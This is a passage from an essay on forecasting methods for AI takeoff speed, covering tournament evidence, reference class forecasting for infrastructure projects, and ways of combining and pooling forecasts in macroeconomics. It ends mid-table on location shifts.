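### From world events to AI takeoff

Tournament questions were short-term, while takeoff forecasts often look several years ahead, which limits how much of this evidence carries over. Mellers, Stone and colleagues report in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that questions in the first two Good Judgment years stayed open for an average of 109 days, ranging from 2 to 418. Those in the 2019 tournament averaged 97 days.

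Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. In an Edge master class (2015), Tetlock said that superforecasters predicted events 400 days ahead about as accurately as ordinary participants predicted events 80 days ahead. The tournament did not ask about much longer periods, but his earlier research did. He said it showed that at five years it was very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than chance, and that those who did were no more accurate than simple extrapolation. This favors simple rules over expert adjustments at the time horizons that matter for takeoff, but the evidence comes from political and economic questions.

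Only 15 of the 399 questions in the 2019 tournament were about technology, according to the list of topics in Karvetski and colleagues' paper, while 279 were about politics and international relations. The 15 included whether a nuclear accident of a certain severity would occur and whether Telecom Italia would announce a deal with another network company. Such questions don't test whether someone can predict the pace of research, though superforecasters' later record on AI questions is a closer test.

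The most serious difference is that little usually changed during the tournaments. Of the Good Judgment questions with a clear status quo, 77 percent ended without a change to it. Someone who leaned toward predicting no change would have scored well, and training people to use base rates pushes them that way. Part of the benefit of base rates in these tournaments may therefore have come from how little usually changes in three months.

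Atanasov and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold where large shifts are common, as in clinical trials, where a few announcements carry most of the information. They doubt that this is a serious problem, since their questions covered upheavals such as the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis. But small steps clearly predicted accuracy only among questions with a deadline that ended in the status quo. Among the remaining questions, the relationship was about a third as strong and could have been due to chance. Only 165 forecasters had answered enough of those remaining questions to be included, so the comparison is weak. Still, a rule of thumb like "move about 11 points" has little support for a sudden acceleration, the case that matters most in a forecast of takeoff.

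Tournament forecasters also got regular practice, because they saw their scores whenever a question closed and could learn whether they tended to overreact. Forecasters can't get this kind of repeated feedback on AI takeoff if it happens only once.

Bayes' rule works for any event, including one without precedent, but the tournaments can't supply the prior probability or the likelihood ratio it needs for takeoff. A forecaster who thinks that 2 percent of comparable technological changes were fast, then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of a fast takeoff, should put its probability at about 6 percent. Someone who reads the evidence the same way but starts from a class in which 20 percent were fast should put it at about 43 percent.

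Estimating the likelihood ratio is no easier than choosing the reference class. Suppose AI systems begin to write computer programs much faster than people can. A slow takeoff would probably also include this development at some stage, so the ratio might be close to 1, even though the development seems to favor a fast takeoff. To do better than guess, a forecaster needs a causal model detailed enough to predict what would be visible early in a fast takeoff and at the same point in a slow one.

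## Correcting a detailed plan by the record of similar plans: evidence from project estimation

A forecaster can also start with the causal model rather than the base rate, by making a detailed estimate and then correcting it for the errors people have made in similar estimates. Governments have used this approach for large construction projects since 2004, so much of the evidence comes from projects with known costs and completion dates.

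### The shrinkage formula

The procedure that Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1977 takes the form of a conversation between an expert and an analyst. It has five steps:

1. Choose a reference class.
2. Find the average outcome in the class and how widely outcomes vary.
3. Ask the expert for an estimate from the details of the case.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict outcomes, expressed as a correlation.
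5. Move the estimate toward the class average, and move it further if the correlation is low.

The last step uses this formula:

forecast = class average + correlation × (own estimate − class average)

Suppose similar projects took 7 years on average, a team expects to need 2, and the correlation between estimated and actual durations is 0.3. The corrected forecast is 7 + 0.3 × (2 − 7), or 5.5 years. A correlation of 0 would give 7 years and a correlation of 1 would give 2. Statisticians call this kind of correction shrinkage.

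The correlation between estimates and outcomes is the hardest input to find. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that, when nobody has kept a record of past estimates, the forecaster can ask how often the expert could tell which of two cases would turn out higher. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000, and could rank 80 percent of pairs correctly. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives a correlation of 0.6, so the forecast is 4,000 plus 0.6 of the 8,000-copy difference, or 8,800. They offered this only as a crude approximation. If estimates and sales follow a normal distribution, ranking 80 percent of pairs correctly implies a correlation of about 0.81 and a forecast of about 10,500, so the shortcut moves the forecast too far toward the average. But experts tend to overrate their ability to predict, which leads them to move it too little.

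The formula also assumes that estimates vary as much as outcomes do, so an expert who has already moderated an estimate should not shrink it again by the full amount. To check for this, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking the publisher what share of books made a stronger impression than this one, and what share sold more than 12,000 copies. If the shares are about equal, the publisher has not allowed for uncertainty and the full correction applies.

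Planners often violate another assumption, which is that estimates and outcomes have the same average. Suppose every team in the class expected to need about 2 years and took about 7. A new team's estimate of 2 years is then perfectly ordinary, and the forecast should be 7 years, not 5.5. The more general formula handles this:

forecast = average outcome + correlation × (spread of outcomes ÷ spread of estimates) × (own estimate − average estimate)

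To correct a plan by the record of similar plans, the forecaster needs to know what past teams predicted as well as how long they took. Kahneman and Tversky came close to this idea when they recommended forecasting the percentage by which a project will exceed its budget. Planners working in different technologies may make similar errors even if their projects' costs have little in common.

The range around the forecast needs correcting too. When people gave ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the right answer, the answer typically fell outside them more than a quarter of the time. Kahneman and Tversky proposed taking the range for the whole class and multiplying its width by √(1 − correlation²). With a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 0.95. If 90 percent of similar projects took between 4 and 10 years, the range around the forecast of 5.5 years is still 5.7 years wide.

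Experts may object that a forecast shrunk toward the average of similar plans will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky agreed but replied that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptional outcomes only by also predicting many that don't occur. The objection is stronger when an exceptional outcome would matter far more than an ordinary one. The forecaster should then focus more on the corrected range than on its midpoint.

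### From past overruns to a percentage uplift

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned these ideas into a procedure for public works called reference class forecasting. In *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006), he explains that the forecaster collects similar completed projects and calculates how far each one's cost exceeded its estimate. The forecaster then finds the percentage overrun that a chosen share of the projects stayed within and adds that percentage, called an uplift, to the new estimate.

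Of 172 road projects, 80 percent overran their estimated cost by no more than 32 percent. A planner who accepts a 20 percent risk of overspending would therefore budget £132 million for a project estimated at £100 million. Accepting a 50 percent risk requires adding only 15 percent to the estimate, while accepting a 10 percent risk requires adding 45 percent. The procedure needs no correlation, because every project in the class receives the same percentage increase. It corrects the optimism shared by the detailed estimates but keeps the proportional differences between them.

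The UK Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004, and the first recorded use came that October. The promoter of Edinburgh's proposed Tram Line 2 had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for risk and optimism, bringing the total to about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the estimate for the Scottish Parliament. Using the department's uplifts for rail, it calculated that the project had an even chance of staying within £357 million and an 80 percent chance of staying within £400 million. It thought even these figures were probably too low, because the department had designed the uplifts for projects at final approval and Line 2 was at a much earlier stage. Flyvbjerg described the case before construction had begun, so his account shows how the calculation was done but can't show whether it was accurate.

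The department later commissioned new uplifts from a consultancy whose data include Flyvbjerg's. Oxford Global Projects (2020), in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, used several times as many projects. These are the cost uplifts at the point of final approval:

| Project type | Projects, 2004 | 50% certainty | 80% certainty | Projects, 2020 | 50% certainty | 80% certainty |
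|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 977 | 16% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 117 | 20% | 62% |

The median uplift for rail fell by half. With the new figure, the Edinburgh line would have had an even chance of costing less than £303 million, so the promoter's £320 million would no longer look optimistic as a middle estimate. Oxford Global Projects considers 20 to 30 similar projects enough for useful conclusions, but the earlier rail figure came from 46 projects and still fell by half.

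The new data also show greater uncertainty at earlier stages of a project. For rail, the median overrun is 19 percent whether measured from the first outline of the business case or from final approval, but the uplift needed for 80 percent certainty is 121 percent at the first outline and 60 percent at approval. Adding 121 percent to Edinburgh's base cost gives £564 million. Early estimates were therefore typically no more optimistic than later ones, but their worst overruns were much larger. These large overruns also raise the average above the median, to 56 percent for rail at the first outline. Oxford Global Projects recommend using averages, after leaving out the most extreme cases, when comparing a project's costs with its benefits.

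### Tests against other methods

Project managers have two common alternatives to reference class forecasting. In Monte Carlo simulation, they give a range for the cost and duration of each task, and a computer draws from these ranges thousands of times to show how the totals vary. In earned value management, they extrapolate from progress so far. Suppose a project with a budget of 100 has spent 25 on work that should have cost 20. The project will cost 125 if the remaining work overruns at the same rate, or 105 if it goes according to plan.

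Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared all three methods on real project data and found that reference classes performed best for both cost and time. Oxford Global Projects say the sample had 56 construction projects, but Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles, say it had one, which Batselier and Vanhoucke compared with four classes ranging from construction in general to office finishing works. Both accounts could be right if the 56 projects were used to form the classes, but then the ranking of the methods would depend on the outcome of a single project.

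Forecasts based on reference classes outperformed the others only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. They were also the most stable, but this was inevitable because the forecaster calculated the uplift once, before work began, and never revised it.

In *Improving project forecast accuracy by integrating earned value management with exponential smoothing* (2017), Batselier and Vanhoucke extrapolated from a project's progress but used similar past projects to set how heavily recent progress counted. According to Oxford Global Projects, this reduced the average percentage error on 23 projects by about 14 percent for time and 23 percent for cost compared with the best earned value methods. Choosing the ideal weight for each project with hindsight would have reduced the errors by 15 and 25 percent, so past projects supplied nearly all the available improvement. However,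 the 23 projects were divided into classes, with only a few projects in each.

In *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010) report a less favorable result from Australia. They collected 52 projects from a state road authority that blended reference classes with a conventional allowance for risk. The authority's manual set the allowance for detailed estimates at 10 to 20 percent, based on past performance, and required staff to check estimates against historical costs. They compared 36 of these projects with 38 projects that probably used conventional allowances and 11 water projects that used risk-based estimating, in which experts and stakeholders agree on a range for each component and a simulation adds the components up.

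| Method | Projects | Average error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend with reference classes | 36 | −9.7% | 14.5 |
| Conventional allowance | 38 | +3.9% | 10.1 |
| Risk-based, by component | 11 | −3.5% | 6.0 |

A negative error means the project cost less than its estimate. Liu and colleagues call the blend more accurate than the conventional allowance because its projects were less likely to go over budget. But combining the average error with the spread gives a typical miss of about 17 percent for the blend, 11 percent for the conventional allowance and 7 percent for the component estimates. The blend did worst on this measure, replacing a small underestimate of cost with a larger overestimate.

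These samples differ too much to show which method is best. One team estimated all the water projects, and the managers of the conventional projects reported their own errors in a survey. But the result shows that a detailed model can do well without a separate reference-class correction, at least when several people with different interests have reviewed each part.

Bayesian models offer a way to decide how much to trust past projects as new information arrives. Caron and Ruggeri (2016), in *Project Management in the Oil & Gas Industry*, started with the average overrun in a group of similar projects and combined it with an extrapolation from the current project's progress:

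forecast overrun = class average + weight × (extrapolated overrun − class average)

This has the same form as the shrinkage formula. The weight on the extrapolation is the variance of overruns in the class, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the extrapolation's error. Suppose similar projects overran by 20 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and extrapolating from a new project's early spending gives a final cost 40 percent under budget. If such extrapolations have a standard error of 45 points, the weight is 225 ÷ (225 + 2,025), or 0.1, and the forecast is a 14 percent overrun. As work proceeds, the extrapolation becomes more reliable and its weight rises.

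Caron and Ruggeri tried the model on three projects. The table gives cost forecasts, in millions, at two points in each:

| Project | Work completed | Progress extrapolated | Remaining work as planned | Past projects and progress combined | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsea | 12% | 218 | 456 | 509 | 523 |
| Subsea | 59% | 380 | 435 | 523 | 523 |
| Offshore | 7% | 95 | 82 | 103 | 89 |
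| Offshore | 62% | 71 | 75 | 90 | 89 |
| Onshore | 20% | 314 | 319 | 416 | 491 |
| Onshore | 68% | 338 | 332 | 385 | 491 |

The combined forecast was closest in five of the six cases. The exception was the early offshore forecast, where the past projects pulled the estimate too high. In the onshore project, the combined forecast became worse between the two dates because it gave more weight to misleading progress data.

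A fuller version of the model added experts' judgments about the remaining work. Its typical cost error was about 11 percent of the budget, compared with 41 percent for earned value management (mean squared errors of 0.0123 and 0.1683). Its typical time error was about 10 percent, compared with 19 percent (0.0093 and 0.0355). These improvements are large, but the test covered only three projects, and the forecaster has to choose how much initial weight to give the experts.

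Oxford Global Projects reviewed the research and concluded that combining a detailed estimate with a reference class gives the best results. Some of the support is thin. In one of the main studies they cite, Kim and Reinschmidt tested their Bayesian method on a hypothetical bridge. A study by Allahaim, Liu and Kong is more relevant to causal modeling. They surveyed managers of infrastructure projects in Saudi Arabia and related the size of past overruns to four groups of causes. Their estimates had smaller errors than either a fixed 10 percent allowance or a standard uplift. A forecaster can use such a model to make a larger correction for projects where the causes of past overruns are present.

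### The dispute over why projects overrun

Flyvbjerg blames cost overruns mainly on bias. Costs exceeded estimates by an average of 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20 percent for roads, and estimates did not become more accurate over 70 years. He argues that if poor data or methods were responsible, estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and they would improve as methods did. He distinguishes honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately give low estimates to win approval.

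According to Cantarelli and colleagues, Peter Love and colleagues argue that complexity, uncertainty and the limits of forecasting explain overruns better than systematic bias does. Estimators can be pessimistic as well as optimistic, and the biases of a group's members may cancel out. Costs may also rise because the client changes the project's scope or materials become more expensive. Jeffrey Pinto adds that correcting forecasts by past overruns relies on effects and neglects their causes. In 2022 he, Love and Lavagnon Ika argued that bias and error both contribute to overruns. Cantarelli and colleagues, who include Pinto, consider the question far from settled.

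Flyvbjerg's averages show that projects tended to overrun their estimates, but they don't establish that optimism was the cause. Clients may add features more often than they remove them, and a project's cost can triple but can't fall below zero. Either would produce an average overrun even if planners estimated the original project without bias.

The Australian data partly support Love's side. Liu and colleagues left out conventional projects whose scope had changed substantially, and the rest overran by less than 4 percent on average, compared with 35 percent across 16 sets of results from earlier research. However, the managers measured overruns against budgets that clients had sometimes agreed to adjust during the project, which would make the errors look smaller.

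A forecaster who only wants to predict the final cost can use an uplift without settling this dispute, as long as whatever caused past overruns still applies. The cause matters when conditions change. If overruns come from changes in scope, a project with a fixed design needs a smaller uplift. If they come from honest optimism, an independent estimate might need none. And if promoters deliberately lower their estimates, they can respond to a standard uplift by lowering them further.

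### Whose errors the record describes

An uplift removes an error only if the error keeps the same direction. Cantarelli and colleagues describe Fridgeirsson's study of 110 Icelandic transport projects, in which he saw no clear reason to adopt reference class forecasting because the existing estimates were fairly accurate. Overcorrection can also stop good projects. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan studied 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank and found that using reference classes would have prevented some wasteful dams but also blocked some worthwhile ones.

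The record must also come from people in a similar position to the forecaster. Most of the evidence here concerns builders, who estimate the cost and duration of projects that they or their clients want to go ahead. Someone who forecasts AI takeoff from outside the industry has no project to get approved, and could as easily underestimate the speed of progress as overestimate it. If developments have arrived later than AI company leaders predicted, that is a reason to correct the leaders' next predictions, but it does not justify the same correction for outside observers. If an outsider expects a development to take 10 years and it takes 6, adding a builder's uplift of 30 percent would increase the error from 4 years to 7.

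Davidson used a causal model to estimate that takeoff will last about three years. This is a forecast of how fast a technology will advance, not a promise to deliver it, so the relevant record for correcting it would be the errors of similar models of technological change. It is easy to use the record of project delays by mistake. In the UK transport department's data, half of 1,318 information technology projects finished no later than planned, and 80 percent took no more than 58 percent longer than planned. Applied to Davidson's estimate, these figures would give an even chance that takeoff ends within three years and an 80 percent chance that it ends within 4.7.

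Even a reliable correction for predicting dates too early might not apply to takeoff speed. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2033. If both happen two years late, the forecaster is wrong about both dates but right that takeoff lasts three years. To correct the predicted length, a forecaster needs a record of errors in predicting the time between milestones.

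## Averaging models, or using one as the prior for another: evidence from macroeconomics

A forecaster can run a statistical model and a causal model side by side and merge their forecasts, instead of starting with a base rate or a detailed plan and adjusting it. Macroeconomics is a good field for testing this because forecasters predict the same few quantities every quarter and soon learn how far off they were. Its statistical models extend patterns in past data, much as a base rate does, while its causal models simulate what households, firms and central banks will do.

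### The best weights

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, merged two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. They found that a weighted average could have a lower mean squared error than either set, and used each set's past errors to choose the weights. Suppose that neither of two forecasts is biased, that their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and that the correlation between the errors is ρ. If the first forecast gets weight *w* and the second gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error is:

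*w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσ₁σ₂

The weight that makes this smallest is:

*w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose a statistical model has a typical error of 2 points and a causal model has a typical error of 3. If their errors are unrelated, the statistical model gets a weight of 9 ÷ 13, or 0.69, and the combined forecast has a typical error of 1.7, smaller than either model's.

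If the correlation is 0.8, the statistical model's weight rises to 1.24 and the causal model's falls to −0.24. When the statistical model predicts 10 and the causal model predicts 12, the combined forecast is 9.5, which is below both. This can make sense because the models tend to miss in the same direction and the causal model misses by more, so the gap between them suggests which way both are wrong. But combining them only reduces the typical error from 2, for the statistical model alone, to 1.95. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that one weight turns negative once the correlation exceeds the smaller typical error divided by the larger, which here is 0.67.

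Correlations that high between forecasters' errors are common, because nobody foresees the next shock to the economy. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, compared the errors of 1,229 pairs of forecasters who had predicted US economic output for a long-running survey. Most of the correlations were strongly positive, the most common values were close to 1, and only one pair's correlation was negative.

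When errors are this similar, small mistakes in measuring them change the weights a lot. Suppose two models are equally accurate, with typical errors of 2.5 and a correlation of 0.9 between their errors. Each should get a weight of 0.5. Over 20 forecasts, their measured errors could easily be 2.4 and 2.6 by luck, and the formula would then give the luckier model a weight of 0.89. Mistakes in estimating the correlation have a similar effect. With errors of 2 and 3, the statistical model gets a weight of 0.93 if the correlation is estimated at 0.6, and 1.64 if it is estimated at 0.9.

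### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In practice, a plain average often does better than weights estimated from past errors. Elliott formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters from the survey, each with at least 15 forecasts in common. He estimated the best weights from the first two-thirds of each group's record and tested them on the last third. Equal weights were more accurate in over half the groups, often by a wide margin. Only 256 people had taken part in the survey, so the groups overlap heavily and provide much less evidence than 9,015 separate tests would.

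*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, also found that simple averages repeatedly matched or beat complicated weighting schemes. In the M4 forecasting competition, for example, an equally weighted average came third on yearly data. Economists call the success of simple averages the forecast combination puzzle, because estimated weights should do better if there are enough data.

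The usual explanation is that there are seldom enough data. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, used simulations and a reanalysis of earlier results to show that errors in estimating the weights can outweigh the benefit of having them. Claeskens and colleagues worked out the cost. If the estimated weight is right on average and independent of the forecasts, estimating it adds this amount to the variance of the combined error:

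variance of the estimated weight × variance of the gap between the forecasts

In the example with unrelated errors of 2 and 3, the combined error has a variance of 2.77 with the best weights and 3.25 with equal weights. Because the gap between the forecasts has a variance of 13, equal weights do better if the estimated weight has a standard error above 0.19. Forecasters usually estimate the weights from the same data as the models, which can also bias the combined forecast even when neither model is biased.

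Smith and Wallis's results support a compromise in which forecasters estimate the size of each model's errors but treat different models' errors as unrelated. This keeps the weights between 0 and 1. For the two equally good models with measured errors of 2.4 and 2.6, the one with the smaller measured error would get a weight of 0.54 instead of 0.89.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a different explanation. Forecasters also have to estimate the models, and the uncertainty this adds can hide even large differences caused by the weights, so standard tests can't distinguish estimated weights from equal ones. If this is right, equal weights may not be better, but a forecaster with a short record still has little reason to expect a gain from estimating weights.

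A plain average can also be worse than the better of two models. If the statistical model has a typical error of 2, the other model has a typical error of 3, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the equally weighted average has a typical error of 2.4. The average beats the better model only if the other model's typical error is less than 73 percent larger when the errors are uncorrelated, or less than 11 percent larger when their correlation is 0.8. Elliott's forecasters were about equally accurate, possibly because poor forecasters tend to drop out of surveys. A base rate and a causal model may differ more in accuracy.

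Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, recommends weighting forecasts equally unless the forecaster has good knowledge of the field or of which method should be most accurate. He also advises combining methods that differ substantially and draw on different information. This favors combining a causal model with a base rate rather than with another causal model built on the same assumptions, because the errors are less likely to coincide.

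### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Forecasts of whether something will happen are probabilities, and there are two common ways to pool them. Linear pooling averages the probabilities:

pooled probability = *w* × *p*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *p*₂

Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds:

log pooled odds = *w* × log odds₁ + (1 − *w*) × log odds₂

With equal weights, logarithmic pooling takes the square root of the product of the two odds. If one forecast is 1 percent and the other is 40 percent, linear pooling gives 20.5 percent and logarithmic pooling gives 7.6 percent. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1 percent, linear pooling still gives about 20 percent, but logarithmic pooling gives 2.5 percent. If either forecast is zero, the logarithmic result is also zero. Logarithmic pooling therefore makes sense only if the forecaster trusts the difference between 1 percent and 0.1 percent.

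Unlike linear pooling, logarithmic pooling gives the same result whether the forecaster updates on new evidence before or after pooling, so it fits better with Bayes' rule. If the evidence multiplies the odds in both forecasts by 3, it also multiplies the pooled odds by 3.

The methods also differ when each model gives a range of outcomes. Suppose one model predicts inflation of 2 percent, another predicts 6 percent, and both forecasts are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 point. The linear pool has two humps, with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.2. The logarithmic pool has a single hump at 4 with a standard deviation of 1. Under the logarithmic pool, the chance of inflation between 3 and 5 percent is 68 percent, though it is only 16 percent under each model. If the forecaster thinks one of the models is right but doesn't know which, the linear pool describes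 that belief better.

Linear pooling makes forecasts wider when the models disagree. Wang and colleagues explain that this can make the pool underconfident if the individual models were well calibrated, but can improve it if they were overconfident. More elaborate methods try to correct the width, though one set of case studies cited by Wang and colleagues found no substantial advantage over a simple linear pool. Equal weights are a reasonable default for probabilities too. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives conditions under which they are optimal, mainly that the forecaster expects every model to score equally well.

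Bayesian model averaging replaces chosen weights with the probability that each model is true, updated as data arrive. It assumes that one of the models is true. Wang and colleagues warn that with enough data, nearly all the weight goes to a single model even if every model is wrong. The method is therefore a poor fit for combining a base rate with a causal model, since the forecaster already knows that both are simplifications.

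### Structural models against simple forecasts

Pooling helps only if the forecasts contain useful information. *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (Edge and Gürkaynak, 2010) compares forecasts from a leading causal model of the US economy with those from a statistical model and with the judgmental forecasts of Federal Reserve staff. The causal model is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which describes how households and firms plan ahead and respond to random shocks. The statistical model is a vector autoregression, which predicts each of seven economic series from the last four quarters of all seven.

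They gave the models only the data available at the time of each staff forecast from 1992 to 2004. They then measured how much of the later variation in inflation and growth each set of forecasts explained:

| Forecast | Current quarter | One quarter later | Three quarters later | Five quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: causal model | 13% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Inflation: statistical model | 17% | 3% | 4% | 0% |
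| Inflation: Federal Reserve staff | 48% | 8% | 2% | 6% |
| Growth: causal model | 8% | 9% | 8% | 6% |
| Growth: statistical model | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Growth: Federal Reserve staff | 13% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The staff's 6 percent for inflation five quarters later is no success, because inflation tended to be lower when they had predicted higher inflation.

The causal model had smaller errors than the other two in most comparisons, but it explained almost nothing about inflation beyond the current quarter. At the six-quarter horizon, its typical error was about 0.9 percentage points at an annual rate, so a 95 percent range would be 3.6 points wide. A constant forecast, set to the actual average for the period, did about as well as the three methods and often better. The comparison slightly favored the constant, because nobody could have known that average in advance. The causal model usually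 beat a no-change forecast. Combining the three methods helped little because none of them added much information.

Edge and Gürkaynak don't conclude that the causal model is wrong. If a central bank acts whenever it expects inflation to leave its target, it removes most of the predictable movement in inflation, so even a correct model of the economy would forecast poorly. But poor forecasts don't support the model either, since a crude model in which inflation varies randomly around a constant also predicts that inflation will be hard to forecast.

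Simpler causal models have an uneven record. Many economists forecast inflation using the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment or other measures of economic activity. In *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, Stock and Watson (2008) found that these forecasts were sometimes better and sometimes worse than those of a good model that used only past inflation. A test that covered a single favorable period could therefore make the causal model look reliable.

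Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, compared a large set of methods and found that surveys of forecasters beat models, often by a wide margin. A very simple rule nearly matched the surveys. It starts at the survey's estimate for the current quarter and follows a smooth path to the survey's long-run forecast. If inflation is 4 percent now and forecasters expect 2 percent in the long run, the rule predicts a gradual fall from 4 to 2. This is also a kind of blend that shifts weight from current conditions to a long-run average as the horizon lengthens.

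### Theory as the prior for a statistical model

A forecaster can use a causal model to help estimate a statistical one, instead of averaging their forecasts. A vector autoregression with seven series and four quarters of history has 196 coefficients linking the series, too many to estimate well from a few decades of data. *Priors from General Equilibrium Models for VARs* (Del Negro and Schorfheide, 2003) took starting estimates, or priors, for the coefficients from a small DSGE model. The data then moved the estimates away from the theory where the two differed.

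The method works as if the forecaster simulated artificial data from the theory and added them to the real data. The number of artificial observations for each real one is called λ. Suppose 80 quarters of real data give a coefficient of 0.8, while the theory implies 0.4. If λ is 0.5, there are 40 artificial quarters. If the real and artificial data are equally informative, the combined estimate is (80 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.4) ÷ 120, or about 0.67. With λ at 0, the forecaster ignores the theory, and with a very large λ the statistical model reproduces it. This is the same calculation as partial pooling, with the theory in place of the larger reference class.

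The forecaster chooses the λ that makes the observed data most probable. A theory that fits badly gets a low λ and has little influence. Del Negro and Schorfheide found that the resulting forecasts were competitive with standard benchmarks. In *On the Fit and Forecasting Performance of New-Keynesian Models* (2004), Del Negro, Schorfheide and two colleagues applied the method to a larger model and tracked how its fit to the data changed as they relaxed the theory's restrictions. This helped them identify where the theory was wrong, which averaging finished forecasts would not have done.

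Choosing λ this way requires a long record of the quantities being forecast. No such record exists for AI takeoff, so the forecaster has to choose the theory's weight by judgment. The artificial-data interpretation still helps, because the forecaster can ask how many real observations the theory is worth, which is a more definite question than how much to trust it.

### Tilting a forecast to match outside information

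Sometimes a forecaster trusts a model's overall picture but has better information about one part of it. Robertson, Tallman and Whiteman (2005), in *Forecasting Using Relative Entropy*, describe a way to impose that information, now called entropic tilting. The forecaster simulates many outcomes from the model, then changes their probabilities just enough to satisfy a condition, such as a particular average. "Just enough" means minimizing relative entropy, a measure of how far the new probabilities depart from the old ones. For a condition on the average, the solution is:

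new probability of outcome *x* = old probability × *e*^(γ*x*) ÷ a constant

The forecaster chooses γ to produce the required average, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives equal chances to growth of 1, 2 and 3 percent, for an average of 2 percent, while trusted outside forecasters expect 2.5 percent on average. Tilting the model to match their average changes the probabilities to 11.6, 26.8 and 61.6 percent, so each outcome is 2.3 times as likely as the one a point below it. Adding half a point to every outcome would also raise the average to 2.5 percent, but it would give a one-in-three chance to growth of 3.5 percent, which the model had ruled out.

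The outside information can be another forecast or a claim from economic theory, according to the working-paper version, *Forecasting using relative entropy*. A forecaster can therefore tilt a causal model toward a base rate, or a distribution of past outcomes toward a theory's prediction. Tallman and Zaman (2018), in *Combining Survey Long-Run Forecasts and Nowcasts*, tilted a vector autoregression to match surveys' long-run forecasts and estimates of current conditions. They report that the tilted model was about as accurate as a more complicated model whose coefficients change over time. They attribute the gains to the surveys, which helped correct for economic changes that had made the model's older data misleading.

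Tilting only changes the probabilities of simulated outcomes, so if none of them includes a financial crisis, the tilted forecast won't include one either. Tilting also treats the outside information as exact. If the outside forecasters are wrong about the average, the tilted forecast will be wrong about it too.

### Growth over decades

Most of these tests looked ahead no more than two years. The best-known finding at longer horizons comes from Pritchett and Summers (2014), who studied the growth records of many countries in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* and found that rapid growth rarely persisted. They call regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme values to be followed by more ordinary ones, the most prominent feature of economic growth.

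Official forecasts had mostly assumed that recent trends would continue. One OECD report predicted that income per person would grow by 6.6 percent a year in China and 6.7 percent in India from 2011 to 2030, according to NBER's summary of *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*. The shrinkage formula shows how much regression to the mean could change such a forecast. If countries grow by 2 percent a year on average and the correlation between growth in successive decades is 0.3, the forecast for a country that grew by 8 percent a year over the last decade is 2 + 0.3 × (8 − 2), or 3.8 percent a year, over the next. The formula also raises forecasts for stagnant countries.

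Pritchett and Summers also used causal arguments to adjust the base rate. They argued that China's authoritarian government and high levels of state control and corruption made a sudden drop in growth more likely than the general record suggested. They did not think a sharp slowdown was inevitable, and recommended that forecasters consider a much wider range of outcomes.

Regression to the mean requires a reference class with a fairly stable average, and even a century of data may not show where a country's income is heading. Müller, Stock and Watson (2022), in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, modeled income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. Some countries' incomes moved toward the others' so slowly that they might not converge within a century. Forecasting the countries together gave narrower ranges than forecasting each from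 its own history, which supports partial pooling, but the ranges for the next 100 years were still very wide.

### When past averages stop applying

The economist Robert Lucas argued in the 1970s that a statistical pattern may disappear when policy changes, because people change their behavior. If unemployment has been low when inflation was high, a government might try to create jobs by raising inflation. Once workers and firms expect the higher inflation, they will set wages and prices to match, and the extra jobs may never appear. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, is a reason to prefer models of how people make decisions. Economists developed DSGE models partly to answer it.

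A causal model can still fail when something changes that it doesn't include. The model that Edge and Gürkaynak tested had no financial sector and nothing to stop interest rates from falling far below zero. It failed to predict the 2007–2009 recession a year ahead, as did the statistical model and a survey of private forecasters. The survey's forecasts improved more as each quarter approached, because its participants could use monthly data and news about policy. The models kept relying on data from earlier quarters, and both predicted deeply negative interest rates.

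The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry studied what happens to forecasts when a series suddenly moves to a new average, which they call a location shift. Suppose a series has varied around 2 for 40 periods, with a standard deviation of 1 and no pattern from one period to the next. It then jumps to an average of 5. These are the typical errors of three simple forecasts:

| Forecast | Before the shift | Five periods after |
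|---|---|---|
| Average of all past values | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| No change from the latest value | 1.4 | 1.4 |
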